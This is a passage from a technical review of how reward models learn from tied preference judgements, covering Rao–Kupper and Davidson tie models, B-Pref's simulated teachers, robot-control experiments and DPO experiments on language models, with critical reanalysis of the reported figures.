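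The previous section described three behaviours in a row, where the teacher ties each neighbouring pair and prefers the third behaviour to the first. Half labels gave a gap of 0.76 between neighbours. The Rao–Kupper loss gives almost the same gap, 0.73, with θ = 2, but a gap of 1.57 with θ = 10. At that larger gap, the model predicts a tie between neighbours 66% of the time and a preference for the third behaviour over the first 70% of the time, so each of the teacher's three answers is the most likely one under the model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a tie implies a gap of zero while the preference implies a larger one, so the fitted gap can only be a compromise between them.

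The choice of loss also affects how large the learned gaps are. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, suppose that the teacher follows the Rao–Kupper model but has to name a winner every time, and picks at random when the answer would have been a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns gaps that are too small. Since random winners and half labels have the same expected loss, the result applies to half labels as well. If the true gap is Δ, the learned gap is

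Δ + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−Δ)) ]

A true gap of 2 becomes 1.8 for θ = 2 and 1.3 for θ = 5. The error never exceeds ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

Discarding the ties has the opposite effect with the same teacher. At Δ = 2 and θ = 2, the odds that A beats B in the remaining judgements are about 12 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of 2.5 instead of 2. If the teacher follows Davidson's model, these odds are exactly e^Δ, so discarding ties loses data but does not bias the gap.

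None of these errors changes which behaviour scores higher, because the learned gap always rises with the true gap. They matter when the sizes of the gaps affect the agent's choice, as in the environments with random effects described earlier. The formulas also assume that the model can fit every gap separately, but a neural network trained on limited data cannot do this.

### Choosing θ

The extra parameter, θ or ν, can be calculated from how often a teacher ties two behaviours of exactly equal value. The probability of such a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(1 + ν) in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues assume that teachers tie these pairs half the time, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 1, and they did not tune either value. Liu, Ge and Zhu tried θ = 2, 5 and 10 and kept 5, which gave the highest test accuracy in an experiment on data without ties.

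Fitting θ to the judgements means minimising the loss over both θ and the reward model's parameters. The loss on ties must then include the term −ln(θ² − 1). This term is constant when θ is fixed, so it has no effect on training. When θ is fitted, omitting the term would give every judgement a lower loss at a smaller θ, which would push θ towards 1, where ties are impossible. In Chen and colleagues' printed loss, this term has the opposite sign from the one their probability formula implies. The error doesn't affect their experiments, where θ is fixed, but anyone who fits θ should derive the loss from the probabilities.

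The data must also contain ties and single preferences in the proportions the teacher gave them. Chen and colleagues built their translation data so that half the pairs were near-ties, so a θ fitted to it would reflect how they assembled the dataset rather than how any judge behaves. In 2024, they could not find a substantial preference dataset with labelled ties, and noted that instructions to labellers typically don't allow ties.

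Even with suitable data, θ is specific to one teacher. Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to label ties among the more than 160,000 response pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Llama 3 70B labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. They set θ = 5 for both, and at that value the Rao–Kupper model predicts a tie 38% of the time even when the gap is 2. A value chosen for test accuracy can be useful for training, but it doesn't estimate either labeller's threshold.

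## How does a simulated teacher decide that two behaviours are equal?

In the robot experiments on ties, the teacher is usually a program with access to the task's true reward, which is hidden from the learner. The program compares two segments by their total reward. In many of these tasks, the reward varies slightly from step to step, so two segments almost never have exactly the same total, and the program needs a rule for how small a difference counts as equal. The usual rule comes from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues.

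### Four steps

Given two segments, the B-Pref teacher works through these steps in order:

1. If both segments earned less than a skip threshold, it skips the pair and the learner gets no label.
2. Otherwise, if the two totals differ by less than the equality threshold δ, it answers "equal" and the pair gets the half label (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise, it draws a winner at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true rewards. A rationality constant multiplies the rewards. At zero the draw is a coin toss, and as the constant grows without limit the better segment always wins.
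4. With probability ε, it then reverses its choice.

The B-Pref teacher declares ties at the second step of its procedure, before any randomness is applied, so it answers "equal" only when the true totals differ by less than δ. Only its single preferences can be wrong. Rao and Kupper's noisy judge, by contrast, can declare a tie between two segments that differ widely. B-Pref also does not simulate people who press the tie key because a clip was unreadable. Experiments with this teacher therefore measure how useful accurate ties are, without testing the effect of unreliable ones.

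The order also matters for pairs of bad segments. The 2017 instructions told contractors to expect ties between two fallen pendulums. A B-Pref teacher with both thresholds enabled would skip a comparison between two fallen robots, so the learner would not learn that they are equally bad.

### Six teachers

Lee and colleagues defined six standard teachers. Oracle always prefers the segment with the higher total reward, however small the difference, and each of the other five differs from Oracle in one setting.

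| Teacher | Setting that differs from Oracle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (unlimited rationality, ε = 0, both thresholds zero) | always names the better segment |
| Stoc | rationality constant = 1 | often errs on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | errs on 10% of all pairs |
| Skip | skip threshold above zero | discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ above zero | ties pairs with similar totals |
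| Myopic | discount factor of 0.9 per step | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

A real person probably has several of these faults at once. (The appendix lists ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text gives 0.1.)

The Stoc and Mistake teachers both give wrong answers, but Stoc does so mostly when the two segments have similar total rewards. Stoc picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake picks it 10% of the time whatever the difference. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robot-learning method against both, notes that no reward function can therefore explain Mistake's labels. The Myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the segment, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

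### How small a difference counts as equal

A fixed δ would not suit every task, because some tasks pay much larger rewards than others. Lee and colleagues instead made δ depend on how well the agent is currently doing:

δ = α × average return × (segment length / episode length)

The return is the total true reward of an episode. Multiplying the current agent's average return by the segment's share of the episode gives what the agent typically earns in a segment, and the teacher ignores differences smaller than a fraction α of that amount. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout, so their Equal teacher judges two segments equal when their true rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the agent typically earns in a segment.

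Suppose a segment lasts 50 steps and an episode lasts 1,000. When the agent's average return is 50, a typical segment earns 2.5 and δ is 0.25. When the average return reaches 500, a typical segment earns 25 and δ is 2.5. Two segments worth 3 and 4.5 differ by 1.5, so the teacher would pick a winner at the earlier point but call them equal at the later one.

The learner keeps all its labels, so its training set mixes ties that mean "within 0.25" with ties that mean "within 2.5". A Rao–Kupper model fitted to these labels would need a different θ for each stage of training. Luce's theory doesn't cover this case either, because Luce let the threshold vary with the value of the options, and here it varies with when the question is asked. The Equal teacher's answers at any one moment form a semiorder, but its early preferences and late ties don't necessarily form one together.

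The rule can also treat different poor behaviours as equal. The pairs come from all the agent's past experience, so the teacher may compare two early segments late in training. With δ = 2.5, it judges segments worth 1 and 3 equal, although the second is worth three times as much. This does little harm if the reward model has already learned the distinction.

The share of ties depends on how much the agent's behaviour varies as well as on α. Suppose that segment totals are normally distributed and the teacher compares random pairs. With α = 0.1, the teacher judges about 11% of pairs equal if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 52% if it is a tenth of the mean. An agent with a steady gait will therefore produce far more ties than one that still stumbles.

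The Skip teacher sets its threshold with the same formula. At an average return of 500, it skips a pair only if both segments earned less than 2.5. A robot with a steady gait will rarely earn so little, so Skip is probably close to Oracle for much of training.

### Results on B-Pref's tasks

B-Pref has four tasks. The two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button (Button Press) and to sweep an object into a hole (Sweep Into). Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on these tasks. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms began by rewarding the agent only for reaching states unlike those it had already visited, so that the first questions to the teacher would cover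 varied behaviour.

Each combination ran ten times, with up to 2,000 judgements for walking and 20,000 for the arm. The score for walking was the normalised return, which is the agent's average true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. The score for the arm was the success rate. Lee and colleagues averaged the middle half of the ten runs so that one very bad run could not distort the result.

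They presented the outcome, with Equal and Skip ahead of Oracle on Quadruped and wrong answers often harmful, in charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, ran the same six teachers with B-Pref's code, again ten times each, and printed the numbers. These are their mean normalised returns for PEBBLE on Quadruped:

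| Judgements | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake | Stoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Metcalf and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, so their score reflects learning speed as well as the quality of the final gait. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured performance at convergence.

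The standard deviations across runs were large, between 0.13 and 0.26. With 2,000 judgements, Equal's lead over Oracle is about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The lead nearly disappears with 1,000 judgements and exceeds three standard errors with 100. Wrong labels do the most harm when there are many judgements. With 100 or fewer, Oracle does no better than Mistake, presumably because both have too little data.

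Ties gave a small advantage across tasks, not only on Quadruped, and this pattern is more convincing than any single row. Metcalf and colleagues tested B-Pref's four tasks and a running robot called Cheetah, with four to six budgets each, for 24 settings in total. PEBBLE averaged higher with Equal than with Oracle in 21 settings, the same in two and lower in one. The mean lead was 0.08, nearly as large as the mean loss of 0.10 from Mistake. PrefPPO did better with Equal in 16 settings, the same in five and worse in three.

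Skip's mean lead over Oracle with PEBBLE was only 0.01. This doesn't show that training on a tie beats discarding it, because Equal and Skip act on different pairs. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as skipping similar behaviours, but their algorithm skips pairs in which both segments score low. Separating the value of the half label from the value of removing a tiny preference would require a teacher that discards the near-equal pairs that Equal would tie, and none of the six does.

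Lee and colleagues also counted ties under different ways of choosing pairs, using PEBBLE on Quadruped with 2,000 judgements. Choosing the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties and better agents than choosing pairs at random. A reward model is often uncertain about two segments because it gives them similar scores, which may explain the extra ties. Lee and colleagues attribute the better agents to the information in uncertain pairs. The result shows that an agent can learn well from a set with fewer single preferences, but not that ties themselves help, because the pairs changed along with the labels.

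### Why a tie might beat a correct preference

Equal may outperform Oracle because training on a single preference widens the predicted reward gap between two segments even when the true gap is small. If two segments earned 25.1 and 25.0, Equal's label of (0.5, 0.5) pulls the predicted gap towards zero, which is much closer to the true gap of 0.1 than the large gap that Oracle's label of (1, 0) encourages.

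Stoc's probabilities can measure the overstatement. At a difference of 0.1, Stoc would choose the better segment 52.5% of the time, so a fair target would be (0.525, 0.475). The half label is off by 0.025 and Oracle's label by 0.475. The two labels are equally far off at a difference of 1.1, where the fair target is (0.75, 0.25), and Oracle's label is closer at larger differences. So when δ is 2.5, some of Equal's ties are worse approximations than the preferences they replace. However, the value of 1.1 depends on Stoc's reward scale, and the reward model may learn a different one.

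Preferences based on small differences may also lead the network to learn the wrong features. To fit the label (1, 0), the network has to score the two clips differently. If they barely differ in walking speed, it may give weight to something irrelevant, such as the position of one leg, and with only a few hundred labels, the rest of the data may do little to correct this. Labelling the same pair as a tie reduces the weight on leg position, just as the tie in the two-feature example removed the weight on height.

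With a wide δ, the labels lose some detail. An agent close to its best can improve only in small steps, and the teacher calls each step a tie. Comparing behaviours several steps apart recovers part of the order, as in the earlier example of ten behaviours.

A third possibility is that half labels help only by keeping the network from becoming overconfident. If so, softening every label should help too. Lee and colleagues tried this on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 judgements, replacing the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and the gains were marginal. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the main problem in that test was wrong labels. Softening could still explain some of Equal's lead over Oracle.

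### What later studies kept and changed

Researchers still use B-Pref's simulated teachers in 2026, mainly to generate wrong answers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists Equal alongside Mistake among B-Pref's models of noise, but its main tests of a method for filtering out bad labels use only Mistake. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) starts from fixed sets of human judgements and reverses 10%, 20% or 40% of the single preferences. In both designs, as in B-Pref, errors never change a tie.

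*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the errors more realistic by replacing the fixed ε with a probability that depends on the pair, since a teacher may err because two behaviours look alike or because an important detail is hard to notice. An Equal teacher would often label similar behaviours as tied, but this teacher may prefer the wrong one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref teachers to yes-or-no labels on single segments. Its version of Skip removes labels at random rather than those on poor behaviour.

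*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies all five of B-Pref's faults to every query at once. Kim and Choi trained simulated robots for 12 simulated users with different tastes, and scored how satisfied each user would be. Their ordinary baseline, which fits a reward model to each user and trains an agent on it, had a mean score of 0.25 across four settings with both Oracle and the combined teacher. Combining the faults is more realistic than testing them one at a time, but any benefit from equal judgements could be cancelled out by harm from mistakes, so the score cannot show what the equal judgements contributed.

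## How much do equal judgements add to single preferences?

B-Pref's experiments varied the teacher. Measuring what ties add requires keeping the teacher fixed and training two learners, one that uses the teacher's ties and one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues came closest to this with simulated robots in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*. Adding their loss for ties raised the average score in all 40 of their comparisons. But most of the gains were small next to the variation between runs, and they do not say what the baselines did with the ties. The tests on language models mostly compare treating a tie as a tie with treating it as an ordinary preference.

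### Ten tasks and four algorithms

Liu and colleagues tested four existing algorithms (PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and SeqRank) on ten simulated control tasks, running each algorithm with and without the squared penalty on tied pairs described earlier. RUNE makes the agent explore behaviour whose reward the model is uncertain about. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's own estimates of future reward perform. SeqRank infers extra preferences by transitivity, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, it adds a preference for A over C.

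The teacher was B-Pref's Equal teacher with α = 0.1, and the learner picked pairs at random from the agent's past experience. It received 400 judgements on seven tasks, 1,000 on two and 200 on one. Each combination ran five times with different random seeds. The score is the agent's true return after training, which can range from 0 to 1,000 on these tasks.

Adding equal judgements produced an average gain of 27.34% over eight tasks, excluding two with extreme percentages. MRN gained most (37.05%), followed by RUNE (30.91%), PEBBLE (28.55%) and SeqRank (12.86%). SeqRank may have gained least because it already extracts more information from each single preference.

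The headline figure is the average of 32 percentages, half of which are below 17%. The largest is 173%, for RUNE on task 2, where the score rose from 306 to 835. Without that result, the average would be about 23%. The mean score on the eight tasks rose from 556.5 to 673.5, an increase of 21%. An agent trained on the true reward averaged 865.

These are the scores on each task, averaged over the four algorithms:

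| Task | Judgements | Without the tie loss | With the tie loss | Agent given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Point_mass_easy) | 400 | 1.2 | 494 | 897 |
| 2 | 400 | 540 | 911 | 900 |
| 3 (Hopper_hop) | 1,000 | 8.7 | 25 | 254 |
| 4 | 400 | 651 | 780 | 982 |
| 5 | 200 | 68 | 87 | 958 |
| 6 | 400 | 672 | 767 | 971 |
| 7 | 400 | 499 | 652 | 953 |
| 8 | 400 | 596 | 653 | 248 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 510 | 596 | 936 |
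| 10 | 400 | 915 | 943 | 969 |

Similar percentage gains can differ greatly in practical value. MRN gained 78% on task 5 and 81% on task 7. On task 5 its score rose from 55 to 98, but an agent with the true reward scored 958, so MRN failed the task either way. On task 7 its score rose from 394 to 712, a large practical improvement. On task 10 all four algorithms gained less than 5% because they were already close to the maximum.

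On task 8, the agent with the true reward did much worse than all the others, although it is meant to show the best achievable score. Its scores averaged 248 with a standard deviation of 304 across runs, so it probably failed to find the reward in some of them.

Three of the printed gains don't match the scores beside them. PEBBLE's gain on task 8 should be 4.2% instead of 1.98%, and SeqRank's gains on tasks 2 and 3 should be 46.8% and 56.3% instead of 40.83% and 50.25%. Recalculating from the scores changes the headline figure by less than 0.1 percentage points.

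### The two extreme tasks

In Point_mass_easy, the agent has to guide a ball to a target in the centre. PEBBLE's score rose from 1.25 to 677, which Liu and colleagues report as a gain of 53,915%. MRN went from 1.6 to 718, SeqRank from 0.8 to 414 and RUNE from 1.1 to 165. The percentages are huge only because the starting scores are near zero, but PEBBLE and MRN still improved substantially, from failing completely to scoring about three quarters as much as an agent with the true reward. Both differences are more than four standard errors. RUNE's result is much weaker. Its mean of 165 has a standard deviation of 289, so most of the score probably came from one good run.

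Fewer than 5% of the 400 judgements on this task, or fewer than 20, were single preferences. Most of the ties were probably exact, at least early on. If the agent's average return is 1.25 and a clip covers 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the equality threshold δ is only 0.006, so the teacher judges two clips equal only if they earned almost exactly the same reward. Usually both earned nothing. Liu and colleagues give the example of two balls that stop in different places, both short of the target. Both have a true reward of zero, but the learned reward scored them differently.

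This suggests why ties helped so much here. A reward model fitted to only a few preferences will give arbitrarily different scores to different failures, and the agent will pursue the failures with the highest scores. Training on ties reduces those differences, so the main difference left in the scores is the one learned from the few single preferences for reaching the target.

The other extreme task is Hopper_hop, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. With the tie loss, PEBBLE's average score over five runs rose from 0.17 to 20.32, and the standard deviation was 40.46. If the standard deviation of five non-negative scores is calculated by dividing by the number of runs, it can be at most twice the mean, and it reaches that limit only when four of the scores are zero. Here it is 1.99 times the mean, so one run seems to have scored about 100 and the other four almost nothing.

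MRN (20.38, with a standard deviation of 40.68) and RUNE (15.45 and 30.31) show the same pattern. SeqRank seems to have had one successful run even without the tie loss, and its result with the tie loss (43.41 and 52.21) is about what two successful runs would produce. Roughly one of the 20 runs without the tie loss succeeded to some degree, compared with five of the 20 with it. If the tie loss had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur almost one time in five.

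Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 3,188% on Hopper_hop, but nearly all of it comes from PEBBLE, whose score without equal judgements was so low (0.17) that a small improvement became a huge percentage. Averaged over the four algorithms, the score rose from 8.7 to 25 when equal judgements were added, while an agent given the true reward scored 254. On this evidence, equal judgements may have helped a few runs get started, but no algorithm learned to hop well.

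### Gains and noise

Five runs is a small sample for tasks whose scores vary this much. On task 4, PEBBLE's score rose from 538 to 651, but the standard deviations were 288 and 393, so the difference is about half a standard error. On the eight tasks in the headline figure, only four of the 32 differences exceed two standard errors, and none exceeds 2.5.

All 40 averages rose, which is evidence that ties produce a real gain. If ties had no effect, each average would be as likely to fall as to rise, and 40 rises out of 40 would be practically impossible.

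The results are more consistent than their noise would suggest. The average difference on the eight tasks is about 0.8 standard errors. If ties always helped by that much, about seven of the 32 comparisons should still have come out negative by chance, but none did. One possible reason is that the runs with and without the tie loss shared random seeds, which would make them more alike than their spread implies. Another is that Liu and colleagues may have chosen the smaller tie weights in six of the combinations after seeing the scores, which would have removed some negative results. The average gain is therefore probably real, but 27% may be too high.

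### Did the reward models improve?

An agent can score well with a poor reward model and badly with a good one, so Liu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward. The average correlation was lower with the tie loss in 7 of the 40 comparisons.

So the reward model usually became more accurate, as one would expect if ties contain information about the task. The agent's scores rose in all 40 comparisons, but in seven of them its reward model followed the true reward less closely. With five runs each, this could be noise. It could also be because the correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two rewards, so a reward model that ranks behaviours correctly but exaggerates some differences gets a lower correlation.

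### What did the baselines do with the ties?

How to interpret the gain depends on what the baselines did when the teacher answered "equal". If they discarded the pair, the learner with the tie loss trained on 400 judgements on Point_mass_easy, while the baselines trained on fewer than 20. The experiment would then show that ties contain useful information, but not that the squared penalty is a good way to use it, because an ordinary half label might have worked equally well.

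If the baselines instead trained on half labels, both learners used every judgement, including ties. In that case the gain comes from the new loss, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether ties are worth collecting.

Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether their baselines discarded equal judgements or trained on them. They write that previous methods "largely ignored equal preference information", and they define the loss for single preferences on a dataset that contains no ties, which suggests that the baselines discarded them. But all four baselines use the cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues encode an equal judgement as 0.5, and the teacher comes from B-Pref, where the learner trains on ties with half labels. The training code would settle the matter.

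Either reading could explain even the baseline's near-zero score on Point_mass_easy. If the baseline discarded ties, it had fewer than 20 judgements to learn from. If it used half labels for ties in a pooled average, those same judgements had less than 5% of the total weight, which is the dilution described earlier.

A decisive experiment would compare three learners with the same teacher: one that discards ties, one that uses half labels, and one that uses the squared penalty with separate averages. Ideally, all three would also train on one fixed set of judgements, because in Liu and colleagues' design each agent is judged on its own behaviour and the equality threshold rises with its average return. Once two agents start to differ, they therefore receive different answers. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a three-way comparison.

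### Training on ties alone

Liu and colleagues also used MRN to train the reward model on one kind of judgement at a time. They chose two tasks, Walker_walk and Pendulum_swingup, because the teacher gives many ties on one and few on the other. Training on ties alone did worse than training on single preferences alone, and training on both did best. They report these results in a chart and in the text, but don't print the scores.

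Combining equal judgements with single preferences worked over a range of weights on the equal judgements. Performance fell slightly when that weight was 1, the same as the weight on single preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from both may take longer to converge than learning from either alone.

They conclude that equal judgements alone still helped. This is surprising, because equal judgements cannot show which direction is better, so something else must have led these agents in the right direction.

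One possible explanation is the exploration phase at the start of PEBBLE and related methods, when the agent may learn to move before the teacher has judged anything. Another is the reward network's random initialisation. Ties shrink the differences between scores but may not remove them, and in some runs the remaining differences may happen to favour the right behaviour. To test whether ties alone help, the comparison should include an agent trained with no judgements. Liu and colleagues do not describe one, so their result does not contradict the argument that at least one single preference is needed to supply the direction.

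### Ties in translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues tested ties on language models, with two translation tasks (Chinese to English and French to English) and one that involved summarising Reddit posts. They constructed the ties themselves.

For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a model with 7 billion parameters and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human reference. They used the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, so half of the pairs were ties. For summarisation, they started with pairs in which people had chosen a winner. They trained a DPO model on all of these pairs and then, for each post, relabelled the pair with the smallest reward gap under that model as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data, all based on the model's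 rewards rather than on human judgements of equality.

Chen and colleagues then compared four ways of training:

- ordinary DPO on the clear preferences only
- ordinary DPO on all pairs, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner of each tie
- DPO with the Rao–Kupper model on all pairs
- DPO with Davidson's model on all pairs

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of each model's output against its KL divergence from the reference model, which indicates how far training has changed the model's output. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO lowered quality at nearly every level of KL divergence. With the ties included, the two models that give ties their own probability reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO without ties, but with a smaller KL divergence. Chen and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

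With ties added, the model produced translations and summaries of the same quality as with clear preferences alone, while changing less from the reference model. This is useful if the reference model has abilities that further training might damage. The results also resemble the finding that B-Pref's Equal teacher often does better than Oracle. In the translation data, the winner of each tied pair did have a higher BLEURT score, though only slightly, and training on the tied pairs as ordinary preferences still made the model worse.

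The experiment has no learner that uses half labels. The half label is the limiting case of Davidson's model, so such a learner might also have avoided the loss in quality. The comparison shows that treating near-ties as clear wins is harmful, but not that a learner needs a three-outcome model to prevent this.

### What the models learned about unseen ties

Chen and colleagues also checked how the trained translation models scored new pairs. They built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from a separate set of sentences and calculated each model's reward gap on every pair. They then predicted "A better", "B better" or "tie" from the gap, according to which outcome was most likely under the Rao–Kupper model or Davidson's. With their settings (θ = 3 and ν = 1), a tie is the most likely outcome when the gap is smaller than 0.85 under Rao–Kupper and 1.39 under Davidson. These are the results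 for β = 0.1:

| Training | Mean gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| DPO, all pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| Rao–Kupper, all pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% | 72% |
| Davidson, all pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 | 80% | 68% |

(The last row uses Davidson's rule to classify the pairs and the others use Rao–Kupper's.)

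The model trained only on clear preferences gave tied pairs an average gap near zero, but only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. The standard deviation of these gaps was 13.2, well above the model's average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. It scored one of two nearly equal translations much higher than the other, in no consistent direction. Clear preferences had taught it to identify much better translations, but not to recognise when two were about equally good.

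Training on ties with the Rao–Kupper model reduced that standard deviation to 1.3 on sentences not used in training. This is good evidence that a model can learn from ties to recognise other ties of the same kind. But Chen and colleagues built both sets with the same BLEURT rule, so the result doesn't show that the trained model would match a person's judgement of which translations are equal.

With Rao–Kupper, the proportion of clear pairs judged correctly fell from 87% to 75%. Some of this drop is probably due to smaller gaps, since a pair ranked correctly but with a gap of 0.5 counts as wrong under this rule. Overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 73%. Always answering "tie" would score 50%, since half the pairs were ties. At β = 1, which keeps the model closer to the reference, ordinary DPO on clear pairs scored 50.1% and the Rao–Kupper version 58.5%.

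Chen and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

### A test in which the model may not have learned anything

Liu, Ge and Zhu used the HH-RLHF ties described earlier, which Llama and Qwen had labelled by saying whether two responses were equally good. Because there were so few ties that training on the full dataset would have made little difference, they built smaller training sets with different shares of ties and filled the rest with randomly chosen untied pairs. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each set, once with ordinary DPO and once with the Rao–Kupper loss at θ = 5. The language model that had not labelled the ties then judged which version gave more helpful answers.

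The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties increased, and it won well over half the time when every training pair was a tie. Its results were slightly weaker when Qwen labelled the ties, which the paper suggests may be because Qwen labelled too many answers as equal. The paper concludes that learning from ties improves the model.

The result for training on ties alone has a simpler explanation. DPO normally starts training from the reference model, where every reward gap is exactly zero. The Rao–Kupper loss on a tie has zero slope when the gap is zero, so training only on ties leaves the model unchanged. If Liu, Ge and Zhu started this way, as the DPO procedure they followed does, their model trained only on ties remained identical to the reference model.

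Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so it must have trained on the winners in the original dataset. The test therefore compared an unchanged model with a model trained to prefer one of two roughly equal answers, and the unchanged model did better. This shows that forcing a winner on near-ties can do harm, in line with Chen and colleagues' result, but not that the model learned anything useful from the ties.

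### Separating the ties from the margin

Switching from ordinary DPO to a Rao–Kupper loss also changes how the learner treats single preferences. The loss on a single preference becomes −ln σ(Δ − ln θ), which is small only when the winner leads by a margin. This margin might make the learner do better than ordinary DPO even if the ties contribute nothing.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that this matters. They used the Rao–Kupper loss with θ = 1.65 and built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They counted two responses with the same overall score as a tie, and ties made up 0 to 30% of each set. They trained two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 1,500 untied pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench, a separate collection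 of preference pairs.

Guo and colleagues report that a model trained with their loss predicted preferences more accurately than one trained with DPO on both test sets. It also did better on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers. But they also found an advantage over DPO on data with no ties, so at least part of the benefit must come from the margin, which they suggest makes the model less sensitive to noise in the labels.

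Their accuracy scores allow a fair comparison between the two losses. A prediction counts as correct only if "the better answer wins" is the most likely of all the possible outcomes. With θ = 1.65, a tie is never the most likely outcome, so this rule doesn't penalise a model for being able to predict ties. Even when the two answers have equal rewards, the probability of a tie is 24%, compared with 38% for each answer to win. A prediction is therefore correct when the better answer has the higher reward, just as it is for DPO.

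Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested a correction for the shrunken gaps described earlier. In a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. All four accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have contained only 240 pairs. If so, the improvement is about 1.6 standard errors. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected version won 56% of comparisons judged by Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen, excluding ties and refusals. None of these experiments used an equal judgement, so they support changing how the learner handles single preferences rather than collecting equal judgements.

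To isolate the effect of the ties, an experimenter would train with the same Rao–Kupper loss with and without them. The comparison should cover both accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the answers the model writes, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on judgements of which of two preferences was stronger. One version, which gave weak and strong preferences equal representation, was about 8 percentage points more accurate on test pairs than the nearest baseline. It gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost accuracy on strong ones, and they found that this trade can make the generated answers worse. A learner that gets better at judging nearly equal answers could have the same problem.

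## How does the share of equal judgements affect learning?

In the robot experiments of Liu and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from under 5% on one task to over 95% on another, and average scores were higher with the tie loss on both tasks. But every tie uses up a question that might have produced a preference, so a teacher who answers "equal" more often doesn't necessarily teach the learner more.

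### How much one answer can tell

Suppose a teacher never errs, answers "equal" with probability p, and is otherwise equally likely to prefer A or B. Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. A choice between two equally likely options removes one bit. The teacher's answer removes, on average,

information = H(p) + (1 − p) bits

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. H(p) is the information in whether the pair is a tie at all. Learning which segment won adds one more bit, but only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where there is a winner. A learner that discards ties keeps only this second part.

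| Share of ties | Bits per answer | Bits if the learner discards ties | Gain from keeping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.90 | 52% |
| 33% | 1.58 | 0.67 | 138% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 200% |
| 77% | 1.01 | 0.23 | 338% |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.10 | 469% |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.05 | 573% |

An answer gives the most information when all three outcomes are equally likely. Above about 77% ties, it gives less than an error-free forced choice, which always gives one bit. The last column keeps growing even where the total information falls. At 95% ties, a learner that keeps them has nearly seven times as much information as one that discards them, but only a quarter of what it would have at 10% ties.

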